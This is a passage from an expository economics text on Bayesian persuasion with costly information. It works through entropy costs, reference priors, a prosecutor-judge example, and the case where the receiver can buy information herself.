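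The only property of entropy that the proof uses is that the cost vanishes as people become certain. Residual variance has the same property, as does every uniformly posterior-separable cost with a continuous and finite measure of uncertainty. The word "uniformly" can mislead, because using the same measure at every prior makes the cost of a given signal change with the prior. A conclusive test reduces uncertainty from H(μ0) to zero, so its cost is kH(μ0), which rises and falls with the entropy of the prior.

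These costs remain impossible even when people can run experiments in sequence rather than buy all their information at once, provided that the price of each experiment still doesn't depend on their beliefs. Denti and colleagues prove this in the online appendix to the published article.

### Repairing the entropy cost

Denti and colleagues repair a belief-based cost by pricing each signal as if its user held one fixed prior. Applied to entropy, the repair gives the cost that Gentzkow and Kamenica had assumed. Because mutual information is symmetric in the state and the result, it can also be written without posteriors. Let πω be the distribution of results in state ω, and let π* be the average of these distributions, weighted by μ*. Then

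cost = k Σω μ*(ω) D(πω‖π*)

Each divergence measures how far the results in one state differ from the results overall. The players' actual prior appears nowhere in the formula.

For example, Test X flags the guilty with probability 1 and the innocent with probability 0.5, so under a uniform reference prior the average probability of being flagged is 0.75. The divergence from this average is ln(1/0.75) = 0.288 for the guilty and 0.5 ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.144 for the innocent. The mean of the two divergences is 0.216, the same as the cost in the table.

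The repaired cost is still posterior separable, but no longer uniformly so. An economist working from the actual prior has to replace H(μ) with w(μ) times the entropy of the converted belief, and this product changes with the actual prior. If the actual prior is 0.3 and the reference prior is uniform, for example, the product is 0.693 at a belief of 0.3, 0.727 at 0.5 and zero at certainty. The prosecutor's free investigation therefore costs 0.693 − 0.6 × 0.727 = 0.257, as before.

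Someone's beliefs can still affect the cost they incur if those beliefs rule out a state altogether. Suppose there are three suspects, A, B and C, and the reference prior gives each a probability of 1/3. The police already know that C is innocent and want a test that distinguishes A from B with 80% accuracy. They don't care what results the test would give if C were guilty, so they can choose the design with the lowest cost, which would return each result half the time in that case. The divergence for C is then zero, and the test costs two thirds of 0.193, or 0.128 nats. Denti and colleagues derive the general formula in their appendix. The cost of each test still doesn't depend on beliefs, but the police can choose a test with a lower cost because they are certain about C.

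### Choosing the reference prior

The reference prior must give every state a positive probability. If μ* gave guilt zero probability, the hypothetical observer would already be certain of innocence, and every test of guilt would have zero cost.

A uniform prior is the obvious default. Gentzkow and Kamenica use it in their examples, as do Denti and colleagues. It treats the states alike, so X and Y cost the same, but it depends on how the economist divides up the possibilities. Suppose the economist splits innocence into two states, one in which someone else committed the crime and one in which there was no crime. A uniform prior over the three states gives guilt a probability of 1/3. X now costs 0.174 nats and Y costs 0.220, even though neither test distinguishes between the two kinds of innocence.

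An economist could estimate the reference prior from actual prices. If a laboratory charged the same for X and Y, a prior of 0.5 would fit. If Y cost twice as much as X, a prior of about 0.1 would fit. The economist could then use the price of a third test to check the entropy formula itself. With a reference prior of 0.1, the 80% test should cost about 13% more than X.

These estimates make sense only if the measure of uncertainty is held fixed. Denti and colleagues note that their theorem could use any reference prior that gives every state positive probability, and that they chose the uniform prior for convenience. Mensch (2018), in *Cardinal Representations of Information*, similarly shows that an ordering of signals that satisfies certain axioms has a posterior-separable representation for a given prior. In both cases, the measure of uncertainty can change along with the prior. In the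 previous example, entropy measured from 0.5 and the adjusted measure from 0.3 assign the same cost to every signal. But if the measure must be entropy, it can't be adjusted to offset a change in the reference prior, so the choice of prior affects the relative costs of signals.

Setting μ* equal to the actual prior is harmless within a single problem with one fixed prior. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition*, note that prior dependence matters only for predictions across problems with different priors. But many economic questions involve such comparisons. Suppose two cities send samples to the same laboratory, and the usual probability of guilt is 0.1 in one and 0.9 in the other. An economist who resets μ* for each city would conclude that X is the cheaper test in the first and the more expensive one in the second, even though both cities face the same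 price list. The choice of μ* matters even more in games where the prior concerns another player's strategy, because the equilibrium then determines the prior.

### When the actual prior belongs in the cost

A cost that varies with beliefs may be right for mental effort, which Sims thought bits were a reasonable way to measure. Bloedel and Zhong (2020), in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*, explain that mutual information approximates the average number of yes-or-no questions someone needs to describe what a signal revealed, if she asks them efficiently.

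Suppose a clerk has to find out the results of many conclusive tests by asking yes-or-no questions. If half the defendants are guilty, she needs one question per file. If only one in a hundred is guilty, she can ask whether a batch of ten files contains a guilty defendant. About 90% of the time the answer is no, and she moves on to the next batch. Otherwise she asks about each file in turn. This takes about 0.2 questions per file on average, and more elaborate schemes can get close to 0.08, the entropy of a 1% prior in bits. Her expectations save her work because she handles many files together. With a single file, she would still have to ask a whole question.

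This argument depends on how often each result actually occurs, so it doesn't apply to a cost measured from a hypothetical prior. Replacing the actual prior with μ* makes the entropy cost consistent with a laboratory's price list, but removes one of the main reasons for choosing entropy.

Physical costs can also depend on beliefs. A laboratory can save money by pooling blood samples when it expects few positives, much as the clerk does with her files. Bloedel and Zhong argue more generally that when people can learn in stages, their expected spending depends on the prior even if each test has a fixed price, because the prior affects which tests they end up running. Denti and colleagues accept this and object only to letting the cost vary arbitrarily with the prior. The case for a fixed cost is simpler when someone buys a test once at a posted price. Liang expects market prices and physical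 production costs to be the same for all consumers, whatever their beliefs or expertise.

One investigation can involve both kinds of cost. Suppose a prosecutor orders the 80% test from a laboratory that bases its prices on a uniform reference prior, and the judge then has to read the report. If the judge's initial belief in guilt is 0.5, the prosecutor pays 0.193k and reading the report costs the judge 0.193λ, where λ is the cost per nat of her attention. If earlier evidence has lowered her belief to 0.01, the prosecutor still pays 0.193k, but the judge's cost falls to 0.008λ.

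## How does a sender who pays for information persuade?

When a prosecutor has to pay for forensic tests, the judge's decision still depends only on her posterior, so the cost affects her only through the investigation he chooses. She learns nothing about the defendant from his choice of a cheap investigation, because he starts out knowing no more than she does. (*Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (Jiang, 2024) drops this assumption.) But the cost can make the graphical method unusable.

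### Why some costs don't fit on the graph

Concavification requires each belief to have a single payoff for the sender. Suppose the laboratory charges a flat 0.1 for any informative test. If the judge ends up at her prior of 0.3, the prosecutor may have run no test and paid nothing, or he may have run a test that came back inconclusive and paid 0.1, so there is no single payoff to plot at 0.3. Leaving out the fee at 0.3 and subtracting 0.1 at every other belief would give the wrong answer, because a test that was inconclusive half the time would seem to cost 0.05 instead of 0.1.

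A flat fee is easy to handle without a graph. Alonso and Câmara point out that if every experiment costs the same, the cost doesn't affect which one the sender picks once she has decided to experiment. The prosecutor would run his usual investigation at any fee below 0.6, and none at a higher fee. But if the cost varies arbitrarily from signal to signal, he has to compare all possible signals, and there are far too many of them.

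Gentzkow and Kamenica avoid this problem by assuming a cost measured by the expected reduction in uncertainty. We can divide this cost among the posteriors and subtract each share from the payoff at that belief.

### Subtracting the cost at each belief

Let m(μ) be the belief that someone starting from the reference prior μ* would hold after seeing evidence that moved the players from μ0 to μ. The cost of a signal is

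cost = k Σs p*(s) [H(μ*) − H(m(μs))]

where p*(s) is the probability of result s under the reference prior. The prosecutor's expected payoff, however, uses the probabilities under the actual prior, p0(s). The weight w(μs) from the previous section converts one into the other, since p*(s) = w(μs) p0(s). Substituting this into the cost and subtracting it from the expected payoff gives

Σs p0(s) { v̂(μs) − k w(μs) [H(μ*) − H(m(μs))] }

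The expression in braces depends on the posterior and on nothing else about the signal. It is the cost-adjusted value of a belief:

v̂c(μ) = v̂(μ) − k w(μ) [H(μ*) − H(m(μ))]

From here the argument is the same as with free signals. Gentzkow and Kamenica's main result is that the sender's best payoff is the value of the concavification of v̂c at the prior. He gains from persuasion only if this value is greater than v̂c(μ0). The charge is zero at the prior because m(μ0) = μ*, so v̂c(μ0) is his payoff from revealing nothing.

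With the prosecutor's prior of 0.3 and a uniform reference prior, the charges are:

- 0.495k for leaving the judge certain of innocence
- nothing for leaving her at 0.3
- 0.098k for leaving her at 0.5
- 1.155k for leaving her certain of guilt

If signals were free, he would choose an investigation that leaves her belief at 0 or 0.5. Weighting the charges for those two beliefs by 0.4 and 0.6 gives the 0.257k found earlier.

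The 2013 draft by Gentzkow and Kamenica omits the weight, which raises the charge for certain innocence from 0.495k to 0.693k and lowers the charge for a belief of 0.5 from 0.098k to 0.082k. The draft therefore overstates the cost of exonerating evidence and understates the cost of incriminating evidence. Including the weight changes the numbers in its example a little.

### The prosecutor's investigation at k = 2

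When k = 2, the graph of v̂c starts at −0.99 at a belief of 0, climbs steeply at first, and reaches zero at 0.3. It then falls to about −0.20 just before 0.5. At 0.5 the judge becomes willing to convict, and the value jumps to 0.80. Beyond 0.5 it falls again, because stronger proof of guilt costs more and the judge would convict without it.

A string stretched over this graph leaves the curve at a belief of 0.13 and runs straight to the corner at 0.5. Its height at the prior is 0.259, which is the prosecutor's highest possible net payoff. The best investigation therefore leaves the judge with a belief of 0.13 or 0.5, and she convicts 46% of defendants. It returns g for 76% of the guilty and 33% of the innocent, and it costs 0.198. If the prosecutor had used the investigation that is best when signals are free, he would have won convictions in 60% of cases but spent 0.514 on tests, for a net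 payoff of only 0.086.

The draft reports posteriors of 0.15 and 0.5, with convictions in 43% of cases. At its correct cost, this signal yields a net payoff of 0.257, so the prosecutor would lose less than 1% of his payoff because of the missing weight.

Gentzkow and Kamenica attribute the fall in convictions to the cost of conclusive evidence of innocence. The prosecutor wants this evidence only because it helps him win convictions. The judge's posteriors must average to 0.3, so the lower her belief in guilt when she acquits, the more often he can raise it to 0.5. When he has to pay for the evidence, he buys less of it, so some acquitted defendants are guilty and the judge's belief reaches 0.5 less often.

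The investigation still has no value to the judge. Of 100 defendants, she now convicts 23 innocent people and acquits 7 guilty ones, so she makes 30 mistakes, as many as before.

### The cost of one more conviction

The lower posterior solves an equation that is easiest to derive when the reference prior equals the actual prior. In that case, w = 1 and m(μ) = μ, so the adjusted value is v̂(μ) − k[H(μ0) − H(μ)].

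Below 0.5 the graph is k times the entropy curve plus a constant. Draw the tangent at a belief p and extend it to 0.5. There it lies above the extended entropy curve by exactly k D(0.5‖p), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The corner of the graph lies above the same curve by 1, the value of a conviction. The string follows the tangent and has to meet the corner, so

k D(0.5‖p) = 1

Writing out the divergence gives ½ ln[1/(4p(1−p))] = 1/k, or

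p(1−p) = ¼ e^(−2/k)

At k = 2 the solution is p = 0.10. The judge convicts 50% of defendants, and the prosecutor's net payoff is 0.297. This payoff is higher than under the uniform reference prior because the same tests cost less when the reference prior is 0.3.

The left side of the equation is the cost of getting one more conviction by slightly improving the investigation. The prosecutor keeps improving the investigation until that cost equals what a conviction is worth to him. Under a uniform reference prior, the condition has the same form but uses converted beliefs and includes the weight: k w(0.5) D(0.7‖m(p)) = 1, where w(0.5) = 1.19. At k = 2, m(p) = 0.26, which corresponds to an actual belief of 0.13.

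The actual prior cancels out of the simpler equation. If the prior probability of guilt fell from 0.3 to 0.2, a prosecutor whose costs are measured from the actual prior would still leave the judge with a posterior of 0.10 or 0.5, but the judge would reach 0.5 in 25% of cases instead of 50%. With a fixed uniform reference prior, the lower posterior would rise from 0.13 to 0.15 and the conviction rate would fall from 46% to 15%. The conviction rates in the two versions therefore differ by 4 percentage points at a prior of 0.3 and by 10 points at 0.2.

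### From free tests to no tests

The table shows the best investigation at several prices k under a uniform reference prior. Spending is k times the nats removed, and net payoff is the conviction rate minus spending.

| Price k | Judge's belief when she acquits | Conviction rate | Spending | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 0 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 54% | 0.159 | 0.384 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 46% | 0.198 | 0.259 |
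| 5 | 0.23 | 25% | 0.178 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.298 | 0.9% | 0.009 | 0.0001 |

For any k above zero, the prosecutor never proves innocence with certainty. The entropy curve is infinitely steep at certainty, so removing the last doubt always costs him more than he gains. This hardly matters when k is small. At k = 0.1, the judge still assigns guilt a probability of about one in a million when she acquits.

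At the other end, investigation stops when the lower posterior reaches the prior of 0.3. Near that point, the test almost always leaves the judge's belief very slightly below 0.3, at almost no cost, and very occasionally raises it to 0.5. If costs are measured from the actual prior, each conviction costs k D(0.5‖0.3) = 0.087k, which is worth paying if it is less than 1, that is, if k is below about 11.5. Under a uniform reference prior, each conviction costs 0.098k and the limit is about 10.2.

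The draft's example of a price too high for the prosecutor to investigate, k = 10, is slightly too low. With the weight, he still gets a conviction in 0.9% of cases at that price, although he barely gains from it. Without the weight, the draft's formula puts the limit even higher, at about 12.2.

### A prosecutor who wants the right verdict

Would a less partisan prosecutor investigate more? Suppose he shares the judge's goal, getting 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and costs are measured from the actual prior. His payoff at a belief μ is 1 − μ below 0.5, where she acquits, and μ above it. Unlike the partisan prosecutor's payoff, his has no jump, but its slope changes from −1 to 1 at 0.5.

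*Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) derives a formula for payoffs of this shape, in a model where one party hires another to run the experiment. If the payoff is continuous and consists of two straight lines, and the best signal has one posterior on each side of the kink, then with Shannon entropy the two posteriors satisfy

[μH/(1−μH)] / [μL/(1−μL)] = e^Δ

where μH and μL are the higher and lower posteriors and Δ is the difference between the slopes. This is for a price of 1 per nat, and at a price of k the exponent becomes Δ/k. The odds of guilt after the incriminating result are thus a fixed multiple of the odds after the exonerating one. The formula comes from the fact that the string touches the curve smoothly at both ends. It doesn't apply to the partisan prosecutor, whose string ends at a corner.

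For the prosecutor who wants just verdicts, Δ = 2, so at k = 1 the odds of guilt at the two posteriors must differ by a factor of e², or 7.4. His payoff treats guilt and innocence alike, so the posteriors are equally far from 0.5, at 0.27 and 0.73. The judge convicts 7% of defendants and is right 73% of the time, up from 70%. With the partisan prosecutor at the same k, she convicts 57% of defendants and her accuracy stays at 70%.

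The prosecutor who shares the judge's aims stops investigating once k reaches about 1.18, while the partisan one continues until k reaches 11.5. When k is 2, only the partisan prosecutor produces evidence, and the judge gains nothing from it. The partisan prosecutor continues at higher values of k because he gets a conviction as soon as the judge's belief reaches 0.5. At that belief convicting is no better than acquitting, so the prosecutor who shares the judge's aims has to pay for stronger evidence before investigating benefits him.

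### What a higher price does in general

Gentzkow and Kamenica also ask which of these effects hold for any number of states, any preferences and any measure of uncertainty. Raising k, the cost per nat, can never help the sender, because it doesn't lower the cost of any signal. It also weakly lowers his expected payoff before the cost of information is subtracted, so he persuades no more successfully than before.

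A comparison of two prices proves this. Let v₁ be the sender's expected payoff before costs from the best signal at a low price k₁, and let C₁ be the uncertainty it removes. Let v₂ and C₂ be the same quantities for the best signal at a higher price k₂. At each price, the sender must do at least as well with the signal he chooses as with the other one:

v₁ − k₁C₁ ≥ v₂ − k₁C₂

v₂ − k₂C₂ ≥ v₁ − k₂C₁

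Adding the two lines and rearranging gives (k₂ − k₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₂ ≤ C₁. The first line then implies v₂ ≤ v₁. The sender doesn't remove more uncertainty at the higher price, though he may spend more in total, as the prosecutor does when k rises from 1 to 2.

The same inequalities imply that if each price has a single best signal, raising the price never leads to a different signal that is Blackwell more informative. If it did, the new signal would remove at least as much uncertainty as the old one. The inequalities rule out its removing more, so the two amounts would be equal, and so would the payoffs. Both signals would then be best at both prices, which contradicts the assumption that each price has only one.

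Blackwell's ordering may not rank the two signals, so the signal doesn't necessarily become less informative. In the prosecutor's case the ordering does rank them, because the upper posterior stays at 0.5 while the lower one moves towards the prior. Each investigation in the table is therefore less informative than the one above it.

Ozbek (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management*, finds a definite direction for the effect of costlier information by considering a smaller set of signals. Each signal in the set has two posteriors, whose distances from the prior vary across signals but stay in a fixed proportion. From a prior of 0.3, for example, the set might contain a signal with posteriors of 0.2 and 0.5 and another with 0.25 and 0.4. Within such a set, costlier information moves both posteriors towards the prior, so the sender reveals less. This result depends largely on the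 restriction, because Blackwell's ordering ranks every pair of signals in the set, so a signal that isn't more informative than another must be less informative or the same. The prosecutor's investigations don't form a set of this kind, since only one of his posteriors moves.

In Ozbek's model, the sender can also influence decisions by paying, after the signal is realized, to bring the receiver's preferences closer to his own. A regulator, for instance, can audit a firm and then spend money on enforcement so that the firm responds to weaker evidence of harm. The regulator does best by spending either nothing or just enough to change the firm's decision. An economist can include the value of this option in the payoff at each posterior, subtract the cost of information, and concavify as before.

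When audits become more expensive, the regulator relies less on decisive findings and more on enforcement at beliefs close to the prior. Cheaper enforcement encourages more informative audits if it is most valuable after strong findings, and less informative audits if it is most valuable when the evidence is middling. Small changes in cost can also make the best signal change abruptly, because the string may touch the graph at different points.

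### How a higher price can help the receiver

If sender and receiver want the same thing, costlier information hurts both. It doesn't affect the judge facing a partisan prosecutor, and in an example by Gentzkow and Kamenica it helps the receiver. The state in their example is left or right and up or down, with all four combinations equally likely, and the receiver cares mainly about left or right. When information is free, the sender reveals everything about up or down and nothing about left or right. At a small positive price, and with suitable payoffs, his best signal includes some information about left or right, so the receiver does better than when information is free.

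A simpler case shows how a price on information can redirect a sender towards a question the receiver wants answered. An adviser works for a firm that can take on one project. It could build a factory in one of two countries, only one of which has enough demand, or switch to one of two new logos, only one of which customers like. In each pair, the two options are equally likely to be the right one. A factory breaks even on average at those odds, so the firm builds as soon as the evidence favours one country. It changes its logo only if it has no evidence about the countries and is at least 99% sure which logo customers like. The adviser earns 1 from a new logo, 0.8 from a factory in the right country, and nothing otherwise.

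When research is free, the adviser studies the logos and says nothing about the countries. He does the same at a price of 0.5 per nat, because 99% certainty about the logos costs him 0.319 and leaves him with 0.681, while the best study of the countries would leave him with 0.545. The firm gains nothing, because at that level of certainty it is only just willing to change its logo. At a price of 1 per nat, the logo study would leave the adviser with only 0.363, so he switches to the best study of the countries, which leaves him with 0.478 and identifies the right country 69% of the time. He is worse off than at the lower price, but the firm now learns something it can use.

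The firm gains because the information the adviser would prefer to supply requires near certainty, which is expensive when cost is based on entropy. The information the firm wants is useful even when it is weak. If the firm had also needed 99% certainty about the countries, the higher price would not have made the adviser switch.

### Detecting the cost from choices

An outsider may not see the sender's information costs, particularly if they include his own effort. Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka (2025), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion*, ask what his other choices would reveal. In their framework, the sender first chooses a menu of options for the receiver, expecting to inform her before she picks one. They list conditions on his preferences over menus and prove that these hold exactly when he behaves as if he were paying for information as the theory of costly persuasion assumes.

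A condition on mixing separates costly information from free but limited information. Suppose the prosecutor, at k = 2 and with a uniform reference prior, chooses a trial worth 0.259 to him over a sure payoff of 0.2. Now suppose that, whichever he chooses, a later coin toss replaces the outcome with an acquittal half the time. The sure payoff is now worth 0.1 on average. The trial loses more than half its value, because a conviction is worth half as much to him while the tests cost the same. Even after he cuts back his investigation, the trial is worth 0.059, so he switches to the sure payoff.

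If he had instead been given free access to a limited list of tests, he would have stuck with the trial, because the coin toss would have halved both values. Models with free information therefore satisfy a condition called singleton-menu independence, under which mixing two menus with the same fixed option never reverses their ranking. Higashi and colleagues show that dropping this condition, but keeping their other conditions for persuasion with an uncertain receiver bias, gives exactly the costly version. They keep a weaker form of independence for menus whose outcomes don't depend on the state, where information is useless and its cost can't matter.

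They also show how to infer the sender's costs from his choices. If someone gave the prosecutor his ideal investigation for free, his payoff would rise from 0.259 to 0.6. He could have bought that investigation himself, so it must cost at least the difference, 0.341. Its actual cost is 0.514. Repeating the calculation for every possible menu and taking the largest difference gives the smallest cost that fits all his choices. This cost is always at least as high for a Blackwell more informative signal. Other cost functions may fit the same choices, though, and the axioms allow many that are unrelated to entropy, so establishing that the sender's costs follow entropy would require further conditions on his choices.

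## What happens when the receiver can buy information of her own?

The prosecutor's investigations in the last section never helped the judge, because he stopped as soon as she was willing to convict. A judge who can order her own tests is harder to satisfy. Matysková and Montes study this case in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (2021; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2023). The sender can choose any signal for free. Its result moves the receiver from the prior to an interim belief μ, and she can then buy any further signal about the state before she acts.

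The receiver's information cost is uniformly posterior separable, measured from the belief μ and scaled by λ. When uncertainty is measured by entropy, the cost is λ times the mutual information between the state and her signal. This is a better model of her own reading and thinking than of laboratory tests.

### What the judge would buy

The solution under entropy comes from Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. Someone who pays for information never buys two different results that lead to the same action, because she would be paying for a distinction she doesn't use. Each action therefore corresponds to one result, and she can choose the probabilities of her actions directly. Let P(a | ω) be the probability that she takes action a in state ω, and let P(a) = Σω μ(ω) P(a | ω) be its overall probability. If u(a, ω) is her payoff, she maximizes

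Σω μ(ω) Σa P(a | ω) { u(a, ω) − λ ln [P(a | ω) / P(a)] }

Raising P(a | ω) slightly adds μ(ω) u(a, ω) to her payoff and μ(ω) λ ln [P(a | ω)/P(a)] to her cost. (The other terms in the derivative cancel.) The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so she shifts probability between actions until the expression in braces is the same for every action she uses. Solving for P(a | ω) gives

P(a | ω) = P(a) e^(u(a, ω)/λ) / Σb P(b) e^(u(b, ω)/λ)

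If the P(a) are all equal, this is the multinomial logit formula, which economists have long used to describe choices that contain errors. Here the receiver makes errors because the information needed to avoid them costs too much. The P(a) terms shift her choices towards actions that looked good before she learned anything, and they matter more when information is expensive.

Matějka and McKay also answer an old objection to logit. Suppose a traveller takes the bus half the time and the train half the time, and the bus company then paints some of its red buses blue. Ordinary logit treats red and blue buses as separate options, so it can predict that she now takes a bus two thirds of the time. In Matějka and McKay's model, the traveller knows that colour doesn't affect her payoff, and she still takes a bus half the time.

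To find out what the judge would buy, we need her posteriors. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after the result that leads to action a is γa(ω) = μ(ω) P(a | ω)/P(a). Dividing this by the posterior for another action b leaves

γa(ω) / γb(ω) = e^([u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)]/λ)

The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. Let h be her belief in guilt when she convicts after a test, and l her belief when she acquits. The equation for guilt is h/l = e^(1/λ), and the one for innocence is (1 − l)/(1 − h) = e^(1/λ). Together they give

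l = 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)) and h = e^(1/λ)/(1 + e^(1/λ))

At λ = 1, the two beliefs are 0.27 and 0.73. The prosecutor who wanted just verdicts chose the same posteriors when his price was 1, because he faced the same problem.

The interim belief μ doesn't appear in the formula for l or h. Caplin and Dean provide the solution method behind this property in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*. When μ is between l and h, the judge buys a signal that moves her belief to l or h, and μ determines only how often she reaches each. If μ = 0.5 and λ = 1, she buys a test that is right 73% of the time. It costs 0.11 and raises her chance of a correct verdict by 0.23. If μ is below l or above h, no signal is worth its cost, and she decides at once.

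### Why she buys nothing

In equilibrium, the judge never has to buy information. The first of the proof's two steps shows that she never wants to investigate twice.

Let U(γ) be her expected payoff from the better verdict at belief γ. If she starts from μ, a signal's value net of its cost is the average of U(γ) + λH(γ) over its posteriors, minus λH(μ). The last term doesn't depend on the signal, so she chooses a signal that maximizes the average. After seeing the result of her best signal, she never wants to buy more information. If she did at some belief, buying it would replace that belief with several others and raise the average of U + λH. She could then have done better by including that information in her original purchase, since the costs of learning in stages add up to the cost of learning everything at once.

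The second step shows that the sender can do just as well with a signal that leaves the receiver no reason to investigate. If any result of a signal would lead her to investigate, he can replace it with the results she would have obtained herself. The average belief doesn't change, so Bayes plausibility still holds and a suitable signal exists. When the receiver reaches one of these beliefs, she doesn't want to learn more, so she takes the same actions in the same states as before. The replacement costs the sender nothing, so his payoff is unchanged, and the receiver saves the cost of investigating.

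The sender can replace the receiver's own learning with evidence he provides. *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková, 2018) likens this to the revelation principle in mechanism design, where a designer can do in advance whatever the participants would have done for themselves. The argument shows that an equilibrium in which the receiver buys no information always exists. Equilibria in which she does buy information can also exist if the sender is indifferent, but not with two states and two actions when he gains from persuasion. Whenever he replaces her learning with his own evidence, she is better off and he is no worse off.

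The argument also needs the sender's information to be free, unlike in Lukyanov and Safaryan's model.

### The prosecutor's new problem

The prosecutor's original investigation left the judge at a belief of 0 or 0.5. If he used it now, she would run her own investigation whenever her belief was 0.5. By symmetry, she would convict half the defendants in that group, so the overall conviction rate would fall from 60% to 30%. This happens at any finite λ, even one so high that she buys almost no information.

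He does better by leaving her no reason to investigate. His expected payoff v̂(μ) is now 0 up to l, rises in a straight line to 1 at h, and stays at 1 beyond. The string stretched over it runs from the origin to the corner at (h, 1), so his best investigation leaves the judge at 0 or h. At the prior of 0.3, she convicts with probability

0.3/h = 0.3 (1 + e^(−1/λ))

The judge convicts all the guilty, along with e^(−1/λ) innocent people for each guilty one. The table also shows the judge's payoff without a prosecutor, after paying for her own tests.

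| Price λ | Belief needed to convict | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts | Judge's payoff with no prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests available | 0.50 | 60% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 48% | 82% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 41% | 89% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 34% | 96% | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 31% | 99% | 0.85 |

With the prosecutor present, the receiver's payoff is the share of correct verdicts, because she buys no information. At λ = 0.5 she gets 0.96, against 0.76 if she had to investigate alone. Most of the benefit of being able to investigate comes from what it forces the prosecutor to reveal. At λ = 2, she wouldn't order any tests at her prior of 0.3, yet the option still raises her accuracy from 70% to 82%. Its benefit depends on whether she would investigate at the belief where the prosecutor wants a conviction.

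The prosecutor also no longer relies on the judge to break a tie in his favour, because at h she strictly prefers to convict.

### Why only the corners matter

With more than two states, it is hard to work out what information the receiver would buy at every possible interim belief. Because of the no-learning result, the sender needs to know only the beliefs at which the receiver would act without buying information, and what she would do at each.

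Under entropy, those beliefs satisfy a simple condition. Matějka and McKay substitute the logit formula back into the receiver's objective, which leaves

λ Σω μ(ω) ln Σa P(a) e^(u(a, ω)/λ)

She now maximizes this over the overall probabilities P(a) alone. Because the function is concave, taking action a at once is best exactly when shifting a little probability to any other action b wouldn't raise it. Differentiating at P(a) = 1 gives

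Σω μ(ω) e^([u(b, ω) − u(a, ω)]/λ) ≤ 1 for every other action b

Matysková and Montes take this condition from *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019). For a judge considering an immediate conviction, it becomes μe^(−1/λ) + (1 − μ)e^(1/λ) ≤ 1, which is the same as μ ≥ h.

The condition is linear in the receiver's beliefs, so the region where she takes a given action immediately has flat sides and a finite number of corners. With three states, beliefs form a triangle, and each condition cuts it along a straight line.

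The sender can replace any receiver belief inside one of these regions with a mixture of the region's corners that has the same average. She takes the same action at each corner, so his expected payoff doesn't change (if she is indifferent at a corner, the model resolves the tie in his favour). He therefore loses nothing by using only corners, and he never needs more of them than there are states. Matysková and Montes call this the extreme-point method.

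At λ = 1, the judge's regions run from 0 to 0.27 and from 0.73 to 1. Four pairs of corners lie on either side of the prior:

- 0 and 0.73, with convictions in 41% of cases
- 0 and 1, with convictions in 30%
- 0.27 and 0.73, with convictions in 7%
- 0.27 and 1, with convictions in 4%

One of Matysková and Montes's examples has three states and three actions, and the receiver earns 1, 2 or 3 for matching her action to state 1, 2 or 3, respectively. At λ = 2, each of the three regions has four corners, so the sender has at most 220 sets of three corners to check. He can discard any set whose corners can't average to the prior. If he couldn't limit the search to corners, an economist would have to solve the receiver's problem across the rest of the triangle before starting on the sender's.

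The same method solves ordinary persuasion problems, because the regions expand to fill the whole space of beliefs as λ goes to infinity. For other uniformly posterior-separable costs, the sender can still consider only the regions' extreme points, but a region with a curved edge has infinitely many.

### When cheaper information hurts the receiver

A fall in λ, the price of information, never helps the sender. If the receiver would act without buying more information when λ is low, she would also do so when λ is higher. The sender can therefore still use every signal that worked at the lower price, and perhaps others.

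A lower λ that hurts the sender does not necessarily help the receiver. Matysková and Montes prove that it never hurts her if there are two states and two actions, provided the sender gains from persuasion at every λ and a condition rules out certain ties. If the sender and receiver agree on the best action in each state, he reveals everything at any λ. If he always wants the same action, as the prosecutor does, he has to offer stronger evidence for it as λ falls.

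With more actions, cheaper information can make the receiver worse off. In Matysková and Montes's example, the state is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and there are five actions, from −2 to 2. Suppose the receiver is a central bank that can raise or lower interest rates by one or two steps, or leave them alone, but doesn't know which direction is right. The bank wants to move two steps in the right direction, while its adviser, the sender, wants to move one. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual move and their ideal.

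If the bank can't do research, the adviser leaves it 87.5% sure of the direction. Any more evidence would persuade it to move two steps. The bank moves one step. This is one step short of its ideal with probability 0.875 and three steps away otherwise, so its expected loss is 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × 9 = 2.

With research available at λ = 15, a bank that was 87.5% sure would investigate further, because it would be close to moving two steps and would want to know whether it should. The adviser prevents this by leaving the bank only 84.4% sure, and the bank's loss rises to 2.25. At λ = 6, the bank is 79% sure and loses 2.67. The adviser's loss also rises over this range, from 0.5 to 0.83, so cheaper research hurts both.

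The outcome changes abruptly just below λ = 6, where research is so cheap that the bank will end up sure enough to move two steps whatever the adviser does. He can only help it choose the right direction, so he reveals everything and the bank's loss falls to zero.

The judge and the bank fare differently because their senders use different edges of the regions of belief where the receiver acts at once. Lower prices shrink these regions. With two states and two actions, the outer edges are at certainty and can't move, so only the inner edges move, away from the middle. The prosecutor uses an inner edge and has to provide more information to reach it. The adviser uses the outer edge of a middle region. That edge moves towards the prior, so he provides less. If instead the adviser wants two steps and the bank wants one, he reveals everything at every price, because hiding information couldn't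 persuade the bank to move further.

Better outside information can also hurt receivers in disclosure games. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that this can happen when disclosing verifiable information is costly to senders, because they may respond to the outside source by revealing less.

### When the sender wants her to investigate

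The no-learning proof assumes that if a receiver would stop learning at a belief she reached herself, she would also stop there if someone else had brought her to it. This can fail if λ depends on the belief she starts from. People who already know something about a question may find it easier to learn more, because they know where to look or whom to ask.

Matysková and Montes construct an example with two equally likely states. The receiver can choose a safe action or one of two risky actions, each suited to a different state. The sender most wants her to choose the risky action suited to state 1. The receiver's price per nat of information is 3 when her belief in state 1 is low, and it falls gradually to 1.5 as that belief rises from 0.55 to 0.88.

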